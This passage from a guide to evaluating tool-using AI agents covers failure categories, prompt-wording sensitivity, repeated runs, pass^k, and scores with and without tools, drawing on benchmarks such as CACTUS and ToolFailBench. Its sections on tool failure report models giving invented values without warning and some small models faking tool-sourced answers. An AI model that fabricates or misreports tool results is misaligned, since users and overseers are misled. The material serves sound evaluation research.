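Selection errors were much more common in finance, which had 29 tools, and in questions that spanned more than one field. Usage errors were more common where tools took more parameters, as in medicine and biology.

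This fits the CACTUS result, but the fields differ in more than the number of tools. GPT-5 answered 41 per cent of the finance questions correctly with web search alone and only 30 per cent with the finance tools, but the 20 map tools raised its score from 33 to 40 per cent. Du and colleagues attributed 22.4 per cent of failures to choosing or using tools wrongly, so most failures had other causes, such as missing a fact the agent needed.

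*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested whether changing the number of tools shown to a model affects its choice. A retrieval program selected the tools for each request before the model saw it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1 per cent of the time when it always saw five, and 93.1 per cent when the program adjusted the length of the list and kept it shorter. On requests where the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the figures were 60.9 and 76.8 per cent. Shorter lists can leave out the right tool, however. In a collection of 3,251 tools, a fixed list of five contained the right one for 64.7 per cent of requests, compared with 61.9 per cent for the adjusted lists.

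An agent's accuracy in choosing tools probably depends more on how similar the tools are than on how many there are. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that selection accuracy falls once the number of options passes certain limits, mainly because some options are easy to confuse. That paper studies "skills", which are longer packages of instructions, so the exact limits may not apply to tools.

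Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ToolMATH*, controlled how closely the distractor tools resembled the right ones. They turned the worked solutions of competition mathematics problems into 12,369 small Python tools and gave models the right tools for a problem either alone or mixed with distractors. Five distractors from the same branch of mathematics made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from about 58 to 55 per cent, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose by one point. Distractors chosen to resemble the right tools did more harm, especially on problems that needed a long chain of calls.

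The combined set should therefore use the full list of tools that users will get and include plenty of questions for each pair of tools that a model could mix up. In CACTUS, the obvious pair is Druglikeness and QED.

### Scores for each tool, and two ways to average them

A combined score can hide one bad tool among several good ones. With the minimal prompt, Gemma-7b scored 85 per cent on a question set covering ten tools. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* seems to report that the domain prompt raised the model's drug-likeness score by about 60 points. If so, the model got at most about 40 of the 100 drug-likeness questions right with the minimal prompt, and its average on the other nine tools was about 90 per cent or more. A developer who saw only the combined score might rewrite all ten tool descriptions.

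Each tool's score rests on only 100 questions, so a gap of five points between two tools may mean nothing.

If the types have different numbers of questions, the developer also has to decide how to average them. Suppose a set has 800 numeric questions and 200 yes/no questions:

| | Numeric (800) | Yes/no (200) | Average by item | Average by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 760 right (95%) | 100 right (50%) | 86.0% | 72.5% |
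| Agent B | 680 right (85%) | 170 right (85%) | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Agent A wins by one point on the average by item, which divides the total number of correct answers by 1,000, but Agent B wins easily on the average by type, which gives the two percentages equal weight. If the yes/no answers are balanced, Agent A does no better on them than random guessing.

Averaging over all questions suits a set whose mix matches what users ask. Averaging by question type is better when every tool has to work, even those people rarely need. CACTUS has 100 questions for each tool, so the two averages are the same.

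### Finding the step where a run failed

Scores for each tool show which questions the agent gets wrong, but the tool trace shows why. The table lists six ways an agent can fail the question asking for the TPSA of C(CS)O (correct answer: 20.23).

| Failure | What the trace shows | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| No tool called | the model writes a number without calling anything | the instructions on when to use tools |
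| Wrong tool | a call to LogP | the two tool descriptions |
| Wrong input | a call to TPSA with C(CS), a different molecule | how the agent copies the SMILES string, or the model |
| Tool error | a correct call that returns an error or nothing | the tool |
| Result ignored | the tool returns 20.23 and the model answers 35 | the prompt, or the model |
| Answer unreadable | the reply contains 20.23 but the marking program can't find it | the answer format, or the marking program |

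CACTUS did not distinguish between these faults, but doing so takes little work when the questions come from templates. The developer already knows which tool and input each question requires, so a program can compare both with the trace.

The program has to check in a fixed order, because an early mistake causes later ones. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, distinguish a failure's symptom from its source. If an agent picks the wrong tool and then fills in that tool's inputs, the symptom is a wrong input, but a better explanation of the inputs would not help. Their scoring program checks these points in turn:

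1. whether the model made a call at all;
2. whether the call has a valid format;
3. whether the tool's name exists;
4. whether it is the right tool;
5. whether all the required inputs are present;
6. whether the inputs have the right values;
7. whether the run then succeeded.

One method traces a failure back to the earliest step that could have caused it, without using a language model as a judge. Zheng and colleagues changed one part at a time, such as the tool descriptions or the user's wording, in 15,456 test cases with seven models. Altered tool results hurt performance most, so a test that checks only whether the agent made the right tool call would have missed the main weakness.

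Other papers divide the steps a little differently. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) has separate labels for agents that never think of using a tool and agents that name the right tool but don't call it. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) gives each wrong run one main label, using a fixed order of priority. One of its labels is for runs where the last tool output was correct but the final answer was not.

Giving each run one label makes the categories add up to 100 per cent, but it hides any second fault. An agent that picks the wrong tool may also copy its inputs badly, and the developer will find this out only after fixing the first problem. Choi and colleagues let the people reading failed traces give each run several labels, which takes more work but shows which faults occur together.

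Runs with many calls need further failure categories. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tests agents whose tools are unreliable and sorts the failed runs by what happened after the first error. The agent kept calling tools without recovering in 48.6 per cent of these runs, and stopped early or returned an invalid answer in another 26.7 per cent. Models with similar accuracy failed in different ways. GPT-4o tended to repeat calls to no purpose, while Kimi-K2.6 more often used too few tools. A higher step limit might help Kimi-K2.6 but would mostly add cost for GPT-4o.

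### Skipped tools and ignored results

In an ordinary question set, a model that skips the tool and guesses correctly is marked correct. This rarely happens in ToolFailBench, where Soni made the tools return values that a model wouldn't guess. For example, a share-price tool returns $247.83 when a model's training data would suggest about $180. The set has 1,000 questions, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, with nine tools for each field. The model needs a tool for 750 of the questions, and the other 250 are control tasks that need none, such as one asking how dollar-cost averaging works.

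Each run has two steps. The model first reads the question with the tools available and decides whether to call one. The test software runs any call and returns the result, and the model then writes its answer with the tools switched off. This separates the decision to call a tool from the use of its result.

A rule-based program and two language models each label every run, and the majority decides. For the 750 questions that need a tool, the label is one of these:

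- clean use, where the model called the right tool and reported its data;
- tool skip, where no valid call ran;
- result ignored, where the answer doesn't reflect what the tool returned;
- output fabrication, where the answer adds invented details, such as a date or statistic that the tool did not supply.

The table gives the results, in per cent, for four of the 19 models. The last column covers the 250 questions that need no tool.

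| Model | Clean use | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Details invented | Unneeded call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Grok-4.3 had the best score. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini tied on clean use, but they need different fixes. Almost all of Qwen's failures were skipped calls, which a firmer instruction to use the tools might reduce. GPT-5.4-Mini ignored a result it already had about eight times as often as Qwen did, and telling it to call more tools wouldn't fix that.

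How often models ignored tool results also varied by field. Among the 17 models that rarely made unneeded calls, the typical model ignored 12.2 per cent of results in finance and 0.7 per cent in cybersecurity, by the rule-based count. One possible reason is that models have seen many share prices and market values in training and sometimes use those instead of the number from the tool.

ToolFailBench counts the tool's value as correct, even when it looks odd. In practice, a user might want the agent to question a share price that is a third higher than expected. But Soni's instructions for the finance questions tell the model to treat the tool's output as the truth and to voice any doubts only after reporting it, so a model that substitutes its own number has also disobeyed the prompt.

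The labels are fairly reliable. The two judge models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77, and each agreed with the rule-based program at about 0.65. The program gave an average clean-use rate of 71.1 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for the majority vote, because it sometimes rejected correct answers that used different wording.

Soni left three more models out of the ranking, and their results show why a developer should read some traces before trusting the labels. Two small models never made a clean tool call. Some of their answers still opened with "Per" and a tool's name, followed by plausible figures, so someone reading only the answers would think the tools had run. The software that recognises tool calls may have been partly at fault for one of these models. A mismatch in how the software converted the third model's text garbled its output, so that output can't be used to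 judge how the model uses tools.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

An agent can make the right tool call and still get a useless reply, which it should honestly report. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents state a value that their tools never returned. They wrote 1,024 items about fictional internal systems in 16 areas, such as banking, stock control and medical results. Each item asks for one exact value that the model could not know, such as an account balance. The test software forces a tool call and always returns an unusable result, so any answer that gives a value is wrong.

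The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 items where the tool's description covered the value requested. A larger model from the same family labelled the replies. A reply counted as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value without a warning, or withheld the value but blamed a rule or restriction that didn't exist. With a prompt like those companies use in practice, 14.1 per cent of replies were dishonest, nearly all because they gave an unsupported value without a warning.

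The rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported its own failure:

| What the tool returned | Status in the reply | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| server error | error | 0.0 |
| timeout | error | 0.0 |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3 |
| garbled value | ok | 23.3 |
| outdated information | ok | 18.6 |
| a record without the needed field | ok | 14.0 |
| empty result | ok | 8.1 |
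| reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5 |

A developer can therefore prevent much of the problem in the tool's code, by returning an error whenever the value is missing or damaged. Sethi and colleagues instead changed the prompt, requiring the model to mark the retrieval as OK or FAILED on a line before its answer. The dishonest share fell to 0.87 per cent. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of the reply was honest more than 99 per cent of the time, so a text search for that word can pick out these runs.

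But every item involves a failed tool, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the extra line would make a model report a failure when the tool had worked. An agent that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. Only one person checked the labels, and on just 30 replies. The main finding about prompts has better support, because three other models also invented more values when the prompt told them to rely on the tool's output.

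With an ordinary answer key, an invented value and an honest report of failure are usually both marked wrong. Sometimes the invented value is marked correct, and not only on yes/no questions. If the TPSA tool returns nothing for acetylene and the agent reads this as zero, the answer matches the key. A developer can test for invented values by adding items on which the tool is made to fail, with "no value available" as the correct answer, and scoring them separately.

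### Marking the answer or the trace

Marking only the final answer is simple and measures what the user receives. Its weakness is that a right answer doesn't show that the agent used its tools. GPT-5 answered 99.2 per cent of the ToolMATH questions correctly when it had exactly the right tools, but it called a tool on only 3.9 per cent of them. Claude 4.6 scored 98.4 per cent and called tools on 65.6 per cent. With the right tools removed and only distractors left, GPT-5 still scored 99.0. A developer who wanted to know whether GPT-5 could choose among these tools would learn almost nothing from its accuracy. (Tools that a model doesn't need can also lower its score, which only a run without them reveals.)

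Marking the trace closes this gap, but it can penalise agents that reach the correct answer by an unexpected route. An agent that can run code might compute TPSA by calling RDKit directly and get 20.23 without using the TPSA tool. Another might call the wrong tool, notice the mistake and then call the right one. Questions with several steps have more acceptable routes, and the developer has to list them all or rely on a judge model.

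A compromise for longer questions is to mark the parts of the answer separately. Du and colleagues attached a check to each condition in a question, and GPT-5 with web search passed 67.5 per cent of the checks but got only 38.2 per cent of the final answers right. The agent often found some of the facts but failed to find or combine the rest. These checks still don't depend on which tools the agent used.

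For a set like CACTUS, with one tool per question, it makes sense to take first-try accuracy from the final answer and to mark the trace separately. Each run then falls into one of four groups:

| | Expected tool and input | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | the run worked as intended | a guess, a remembered value or another valid route |
| Wrong answer | a misread result, an unreadable reply or a fault in the marking | a failure to use the tools |

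The share of correct answers given without a tool call matters most for yes/no questions, where guesses often succeed. If an agent scores 90 per cent but made no tool call for a third of its correct answers, its score may drop on questions that are harder to guess.

The developer should read the runs in the lower left group first. In these runs the agent made the correct call but its answer was marked wrong, and on a single-tool question few things can go wrong after the call. Some of these answers will turn out to be correct and wrongly rejected by the marking program.

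## Correct on the first try: wording and repeated runs

First-try accuracy is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly from one wording, in one run, without help from the user. Help means anything the user adds after seeing a reply, such as a hint, a correction or a rephrased question. A prompt the developer wrote in advance isn't help, because the agent gets it with every question. If a tool returns an error and the agent corrects its own call, the answer still counts as a first try.

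The rule suits users who can't recognise a wrong answer. A chemist who asks for the TPSA of an unfamiliar compound has no reason to doubt a reply of 35, so won't think to rephrase the question. The rule is stricter than necessary when the failure is obvious, such as an error message, because the user can simply ask again.

First-try accuracy doesn't show what happens when users word the question differently. CACTUS uses one template per tool, so all 100 of its TPSA questions begin "What is the TPSA of", and TPSA is also the name of the tool. Mistral-7b's 97 per cent accuracy was therefore measured on ten sentence patterns. The instructions for writing questions in *SciToolAgent-Evo* (2026) instead require each question to imply the property in standard scientific terms without naming a tool, so the agent must work out which tool fits.

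### Six models under five wordings

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much the wording of a question matters when models have tools. Besides the RDKit questions about molecules, they gave their six open models questions about graphs (networks of nodes and links), written music, financial tables and mathematics. Each of the five domains had five wordings, which asked the same question but differed in the order of the prompt's parts and in the instruction on how to answer. One molecule wording ends "Reply with a single letter", and another shows the molecule first and ends "Respond with only the option letter".

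They measured the wording spread of each pair of models, which is how much the accuracy gap between the two changes across wordings:

S = max D(w) − min D(w)

D(w) is model A's accuracy minus model B's under wording w. If D(w) ranges from −2 to 10 points across wordings, the spread is 12 points.

To find out where the spread came from, they ran the same items under several conditions. The table shows the range of accuracy, in per cent, for the six models on the molecule questions.

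| Condition | What the model gets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | the question only, answered at once | 38–52 |
| Reasoning | the question, with room to reason in writing | 46–57 |
| Constant tools | tools that always reply "no information" | 33–51 |
| Working tools | tools that compute the property | 75–100 |
| Supplied report | the tool's result, already printed in the prompt | 98–100 |

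Constant tools keep the tool descriptions, the calls and the step limit, but return no useful information. On molecules, accuracy with constant tools was about the same as without tools, so the gain from the real tools came from their results, not the extra steps.

On molecules, the median wording spread was 17 points with working tools and 2 points with supplied reports. Tools widened the spread for many pairs, although Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted that tools would halve it for every pair. In 4 of the 15 pairs, one model was clearly ahead on molecules under one wording and clearly behind under another. This never happened when the models answered without tools.

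### Why the wording changed the scores

The tools return the same results however a question is worded, but only if the model calls them. One question is how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) are in C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br. One of the tools returns the correct answer, 10. Qwen3-8B called that tool and answered correctly under four of the five wordings. Under the fifth, which shows the molecule before the question, it started counting atoms in prose, reached its output limit without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. When the prompt already included the tool's result, it answered correctly under all five.

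A model's accuracy depends on how often it calls a tool:

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Here c is the share of runs with at least one call, a₁ is the accuracy of those runs and a₀ is the accuracy of the rest. On molecules, a₁ was between 97 and 100 per cent under every wording. Suppose a model gets 98 per cent right when it calls a tool and 45 per cent when it doesn't. If a new wording makes it call the tool in only 60 per cent of runs instead of all of them, its accuracy falls from 98 to about 77 per cent. The accuracy of a second model that always calls the tool doesn't change, so the gap between the two models changes by 21 points.

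By Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measure, differences in call frequency accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the gaps between models on molecules, 75 per cent on graphs and 57 per cent on music. They accounted for under 10 per cent on tables and mathematics, where the tools return single values that the model still has to combine to reach the answer. Constant tools did more harm in these two domains. On the table questions, four of the six models kept calling the empty tools until they reached the six-call limit in 17 to 68 per cent of runs.

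One cause was the instruction to give only the answer. Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model tested separately, called a tool in at most 3 per cent of runs when the molecule or graph wording asked for the bare letter, and in at least 61 per cent under the other wordings. When every wording ended with the same neutral sentence, it called a tool in every run. For Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, removing the instruction made little difference. Qwen2.5-72B was arguably obeying the instruction, since a tool call is not a bare letter. But a developer who adds "answer only" to make marking easier may stop the model from using its tools. Asking for a fixed line at the end of the run is safer.

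### What removed the effect

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Each row of the table covers 12 comparisons, from three pairs of models and four notations for the molecules. The last column gives the number of comparisons in which tools widened the spread relative to direct answers.

| Set-up | Wider spread (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Tool calls written as plain text | 10 |
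| Third version of the tool description | 9 |
| "Answer only" instruction removed | 7 |
| First answer without a call refused | 1 |
| Second version of the tool description | 0 |
| Model's native tool-calling interface | 0 |
| Half of the tool results replaced by wrong ones | 0 |

The native interface is the format for tool calls that a model's developer built into it. When tested with it, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B all called a tool in every molecule run. The second tool description also made the three models in its group call tools nearly every time, but the third description did not, so rewriting a description may or may not help.

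The last row shows why a small spread is not enough. Half of the tool results were wrong, so it no longer mattered much whether a model called a tool.

The native interface worked less well elsewhere. On graphs, it reduced the number of wider comparisons from four of nine to one of nine. On tables, Mistral-Small-24B called a tool in 28 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the wording. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B did so in 24 to 84 per cent.

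These results matter most for agents like CACTUS, whose models write their calls as plain text. They are weaker evidence about current frontier agents, because the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3 family, the models with 14 billion parameters or more called tools under almost every wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also included most domains only if wording already affected the scores there, so the study can't show how common the problem is. The spread also depends on the number of wordings. For three of the models, using ten wordings instead of five almost tripled the median spread on molecules.

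On average, choosing the best model under one wording and then using it under the other four lost only 3 points of accuracy on music and less than 1 point in the other domains.

### Rephrasing the user's request

In *Lost in the Request* (2026), Chen, Dutt and colleagues rewrote the requests and found similar failures in a much newer model. They gave GPT-5.6-terra email questions from EnronQA, where a search program supplies the relevant emails, and tasks from two agent tests, ToolTalk and WorkBench. The table gives the original scores in per cent and the changes in percentage points. Each test has its own measure of success, so the columns can't be compared.

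| Request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |

Casual wording made no significant difference on any test, and neither did formal wording on EnronQA. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent called no tool from 0.4 to 12.2 per cent, and accuracy fell by about the same amount. Formal requests often put the action in a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could move the meeting to Friday."

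The ToolTalk figures are less certain because the test has only 50 conversations and a plain, shorter rewrite also led to a 9-point drop. Kimi-K2.6 lost 14.3 points on ToolTalk with indirect requests. It lost 3.5 points with formal requests, which was not significant.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are marked. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, rephrased 200 requests from a public test and checked whether nine models still wrote the right tool call. Scores fell by 8 to 19 per cent. When "Miami,Florida" became "Miami,FL" in one request, the models filled in the location as "Miami, FL", but the answer key accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL".

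Mismatched input values like this one made up 70 to 90 per cent of the errors, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures to the marking. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell 14 points, from 96.5 to 82.5 per cent. If the same proportions hold for that model, only about one to four of those points reflect a real weakness. Marking final answers avoids this problem, because a weather tool that accepts either spelling returns the same forecast for both.

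Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentRobustBench* that changes in wording mattered much less than other disturbances. They tested 21 models on 199 requests. Most of the models were open, and the open ones had at most 32 billion parameters. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 per cent, while misleading tool details lowered it by about 40 per cent and tool errors by about 30. The researchers ran each model in the format it was trained for, which may partly explain why paraphrases had so little effect.

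### Checking that two wordings mean the same

A paraphrase test is fair only if the answer key is correct for every wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski avoided most of the risk of a mismatch by leaving the question itself unchanged. When a model rewrites the question, someone has to check that the answer key still applies.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor had Llama-3.1-70B write the paraphrases, and one of the two researchers read 50 of them and found no change in meaning. Chen and colleagues checked more thoroughly. A program rejected any rewrite that changed a number or a protected detail, such as an email address, and a language model then judged whether the rewrite asked for exactly the same thing. Two of the researchers also independently labelled whether 120 rewrites kept the original intent, and they agreed on every one.

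Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used indirect evidence to judge about 265,000 paraphrases of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five per question, and 34 models answered them without tools. Average accuracy was 54 per cent on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which suggests that the later ones were no harder but doesn't show that either kept the original meaning. Lunardi and colleagues still planned to check paraphrases by hand.

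Most of the models did worse on paraphrases than on the original questions. Some of that loss may have occurred because the paraphrases changed the meaning, or because the models had seen the original wording in training. The ranking of the models barely changed, but their average accuracy ranged from 24 to 87 per cent, and only a large effect would reorder models that far apart.

For questions like those in CACTUS, a program can confirm that the SMILES string is identical in every wording, but an expert needs to check the property name. Rewriting a TPSA question as "What is the polar surface area of C(CS)O?" makes it ambiguous, because chemists also compute polar surface area from a molecule's three-dimensional shape, and that value can differ from the TPSA. Rewriting a yes/no question can reverse the answer, for example if "pass the blood-brain barrier" becomes "stay out of the brain".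 Lunardi and colleagues told their model to avoid negations when paraphrasing.

Templates keep the checking manageable, because five wordings for each of the ten CACTUS tools would mean 40 new templates, which a chemist could read in about an hour.

### Scores over several wordings

With several wordings per item, a developer can report three scores:

- Mean accuracy is the average of the scores under each wording.
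- Worst-wording accuracy is the lowest of those scores.
- All-wordings accuracy is the share of items that the agent gets right under every wording.

Suppose an agent answers 100 items, each under five wordings. It gets 80 items right under all five and the other 20 right under three. That makes 80 × 5 + 20 × 3 = 460 correct answers out of 500, so its mean accuracy is 92 per cent, while its all-wordings score is 80 per cent.

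The worst-wording score depends on where the 40 wrong answers fall. The table shows two possibilities, in per cent.

| Wrong answers | Wording 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Worst | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 80 |
| All in wordings 4 and 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 92 | 80 | 80 |

In the first case, a test with any one of the wordings would have given 92 per cent. In the second, it would have given 100 or 80 per cent, depending on the wording. The second case is easier to fix, because the developer can compare the tool traces from wordings 4 and 5 with those from the other wordings and look for missing calls.

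The mean across wordings estimates how well the agent will do for users who phrase questions differently, provided the test wordings resemble theirs. The all-wordings score is stricter and can only stay the same or fall as the developer adds wordings, so it is hard to interpret without the number of wordings.

If the budget allows only one run per item, the developer can assign each item a wording at random. This gives a fair estimate of the mean, but it can't show which items depend on the wording.

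### Repeated runs and pass^k

An agent can also give different answers to exactly the same question. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and small differences remain in practice even when developers set them to always take the most likely one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this setting and repeated some of their runs. In one molecule run with tools, 3.8 per cent of the answers changed. In a table run with Phi-4, 49 per cent of the numbers changed, though a changed number can still be right under the tolerance or wrong both times. The gaps between models changed by only 3.6 points at most.

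Results vary more on longer tasks. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on 108 professional tasks and graded each result as pass, partial or fail. Depending on the agent, 18 to 46 per cent of the tasks got different grades across the five runs. They also cite a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, in which scores from single runs differed by up to 6 points.

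Averaging several runs gives a steadier score. Yu and colleagues averaged three runs on 223 college chemistry questions. But an average doesn't show whether an agent fails the same questions every time or different ones.

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of the same item. If it succeeds on a single run with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

pass^k = p^k

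For a whole set, the developer computes this for each item and averages the results. Two agents with a mean accuracy of 92 per cent can differ widely:

- If every item has a 92 per cent chance of success, pass^5 is 0.92⁵, or about 66 per cent.
- If 80 items always succeed and 20 succeed 60 per cent of the time, pass^5 is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6⁵, or about 82 per cent.

The first agent is slightly unreliable on every item, while the second is dependable on all but 20, and the developer can look for what those 20 have in common.

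The developer has to estimate p from repeated runs. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a result that is too high on average. For an item with c successes in n runs, a better estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the runs. With three successes in five runs and k = 2, this gives 3/10, or 30 per cent, whereas 0.6² gives 36 per cent.

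Pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one does. For an item with a 0.6 chance of success on each run, pass@5 is 99 per cent and pass^5 is 8 per cent. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily check each attempt, such as writing code that has to pass a test. A chemist who can't tell which of five TPSA values is right doesn't benefit from one of them being correct.

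Repeating an attempt unchanged may not help much. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) altered tool descriptions, input names and tool lists, then let Qwen3.5-9B try again with nothing else changed. Its accuracy on 300 dialogues rose only from 71.3 to 72.7 per cent. When a program checked the call and gave the model the specific errors, accuracy reached 81.3 per cent. Because this correction happens within the run, without the user, the corrected answers would count as first-try successes.

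Asking each of the 1,000 CACTUS questions three times in each of five wordings takes 15,000 runs. At the speed of Mistral-7b with the domain prompt, that would take almost ten hours, compared with 39 minutes for a single pass. Using 20 molecules per tool instead of 100 would cut the time to about two hours. The developer could use the full set for the ordinary first-try score and the smaller one to measure variation across wordings and runs.

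### When the agent should ask back

Under the first-try rule, a clarifying question counts as a failure because the run ends without an answer. That is right when the user's question is clear. But if a user writes "What is the TPSA?" and names no molecule, the only good response is to ask which one, because any molecule the agent picked would be a guess.

When2Call tests whether a model can tell when to call a tool, when to ask for information and when its tools can't do the job. *When History Lies* (2026) uses it to check a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on tool use with misleading conversation histories. The model made unsupported tool calls 34 per cent of the time, down from 50 per cent before the training. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard includes requests that none of the available tools fits and conversations with missing tools or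 inputs.

A developer can test whether an agent asks for missing information by deleting the SMILES string from some questions and storing "asks for the molecule" as the correct response. A script can then supply the molecule and grade the agent's next answer against the original answer key. These items need a separate score. An agent that always asks would get full marks on them, so the developer should also count how often it asks about questions that were already clear.

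When a question is ambiguous, answering for each interpretation is sometimes better than asking the user to clarify. If a user wants the TPSA of C(CS)O and doesn't mention sulphur, the agent can reply "20.23 Å², or about 59 if sulphur counts as polar". This saves the user a turn and gives more information than the answer key. A marking program that rejects replies with two numbers would mark it wrong, so unless the question names the convention, the program should accept a reply that gives both values and explains them.

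## Comparing runs with and without tools

Even a first-try score averaged over several wordings and runs doesn't show how much the tools contributed. If an agent scores 85 per cent, the tools may have added 60 points or five, or they may have lowered the score. To find out, the developer needs to run the same model on the same items without tools. ToolQA's no-tool baselines were so low that the tools must account for almost all of an agent's score there, but on most question sets their contribution is less obvious.

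### Kept, gained and lost items

Subtracting the baseline from the score with tools gives the net effect, but it hides the questions on which tools did harm. Comparing the two runs item by item shows them:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | kept | lost |
| Wrong without tools | gained | never solved |

Two figures follow from these counts, where N is the number of items:

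change in accuracy = (gained − lost) / N

retention = kept / (kept + lost)

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without tools, and tools raise both scores by 3 points. Model A gains 60 correct answers and loses 30, so its retention is 95 per cent. Model B gains 200 and loses 170, so its retention is 72 per cent. People who already relied on model B would notice many new mistakes.

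The counts also show how far to trust the 3 points. The standard error of the change, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / N) / N

This gives 0.9 points for model A and 1.9 for model B. Model A's improvement is clear, while model B's could be chance.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) points out that two systems can reach the same accuracy by solving mostly the same questions or mostly different ones, and that only the second case suggests that tools make new problems solvable. On several sets of questions about charts, mathematics and text in images, a model trained without tool calls matched or outperformed tool-using agents.

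### Two hundred questions for a geochemistry simulator

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* reports these counts for five models. PHREEQC is an open-source program that simulates reactions between water, minerals and dissolved substances, for example to predict the scale that builds up in geothermal wells. The 200 multiple-choice questions come from 21 simulation scenarios that specialists wrote and checked.

To answer a question as intended, the agent writes an input file, runs the simulator, finds the right number in the output and saves a file containing only the letter of its answer. It has tools for these jobs and a limit of 24 steps. The developers tested four conditions:

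- Direct: the model gives a letter at once.
- Step by step: the model reasons in writing before it answers.
- Tools with an outline: the simulator's output goes into a file, and the agent gets a list of section headings with line numbers, so it has to open the sections it needs.
- Tools with full text: the agent gets the output itself, shortened to 100,000 characters if necessary.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

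| Model | Direct | Step by step | Tools, outline | Tools, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5 | 40.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

An agent that always answered "A" would score 31.5 per cent, so the direct scores are close to guessing, and two are below that figure. Written reasoning changed the scores by between −4 and +8 points. Sonnet gained six points with it but wrote 140 times as much text. With the simulator, the first five models scored between 15 and 41.5 points above their better no-tool scores. This fits the design of the questions, whose answers are quantities that the simulation computes.

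### Were the lost items ever known?

The next table compares the direct run with the outline run. The last column, calculated from the other counts, gives the share of items a model missed without tools that it answered correctly with them.

| Model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved | Retention (%) | Gained, of items wrong without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 97 | 14 | 19 | 83.3 | 83.6 |
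| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 104 | 10 | 22 | 86.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 110 | 19 | 36 | 64.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 77 | 24 | 68 | 56.4 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 62 | 32 | 60 | 59.0 | 50.8 |

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* interprets the lost items as ability that the tool loop turned into errors. The last two columns suggest a milder explanation, that many of the direct answers were lucky guesses. With tools, Opus correctly answered 83 per cent of the items it had got right without them and 84 per cent of those it had got wrong, so its success without tools barely predicted its success with them. A model that guessed every answer would get about 50 of the 200 right, and GPT-5.4 got 54 without tools. Only GPT-5.4 did noticeably worse with tools on the items it had got right without them than on those it had got wrong, and with 54 items in the first group the difference could be chance.

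Ordinary variation between runs also produces lost items. The developers ran GPT-5.1 four times with the outline. It got 42 items right every time and 40 wrong every time, and its results on the other 118 varied from run to run. It would probably get some of its 32 lost items right in another run.

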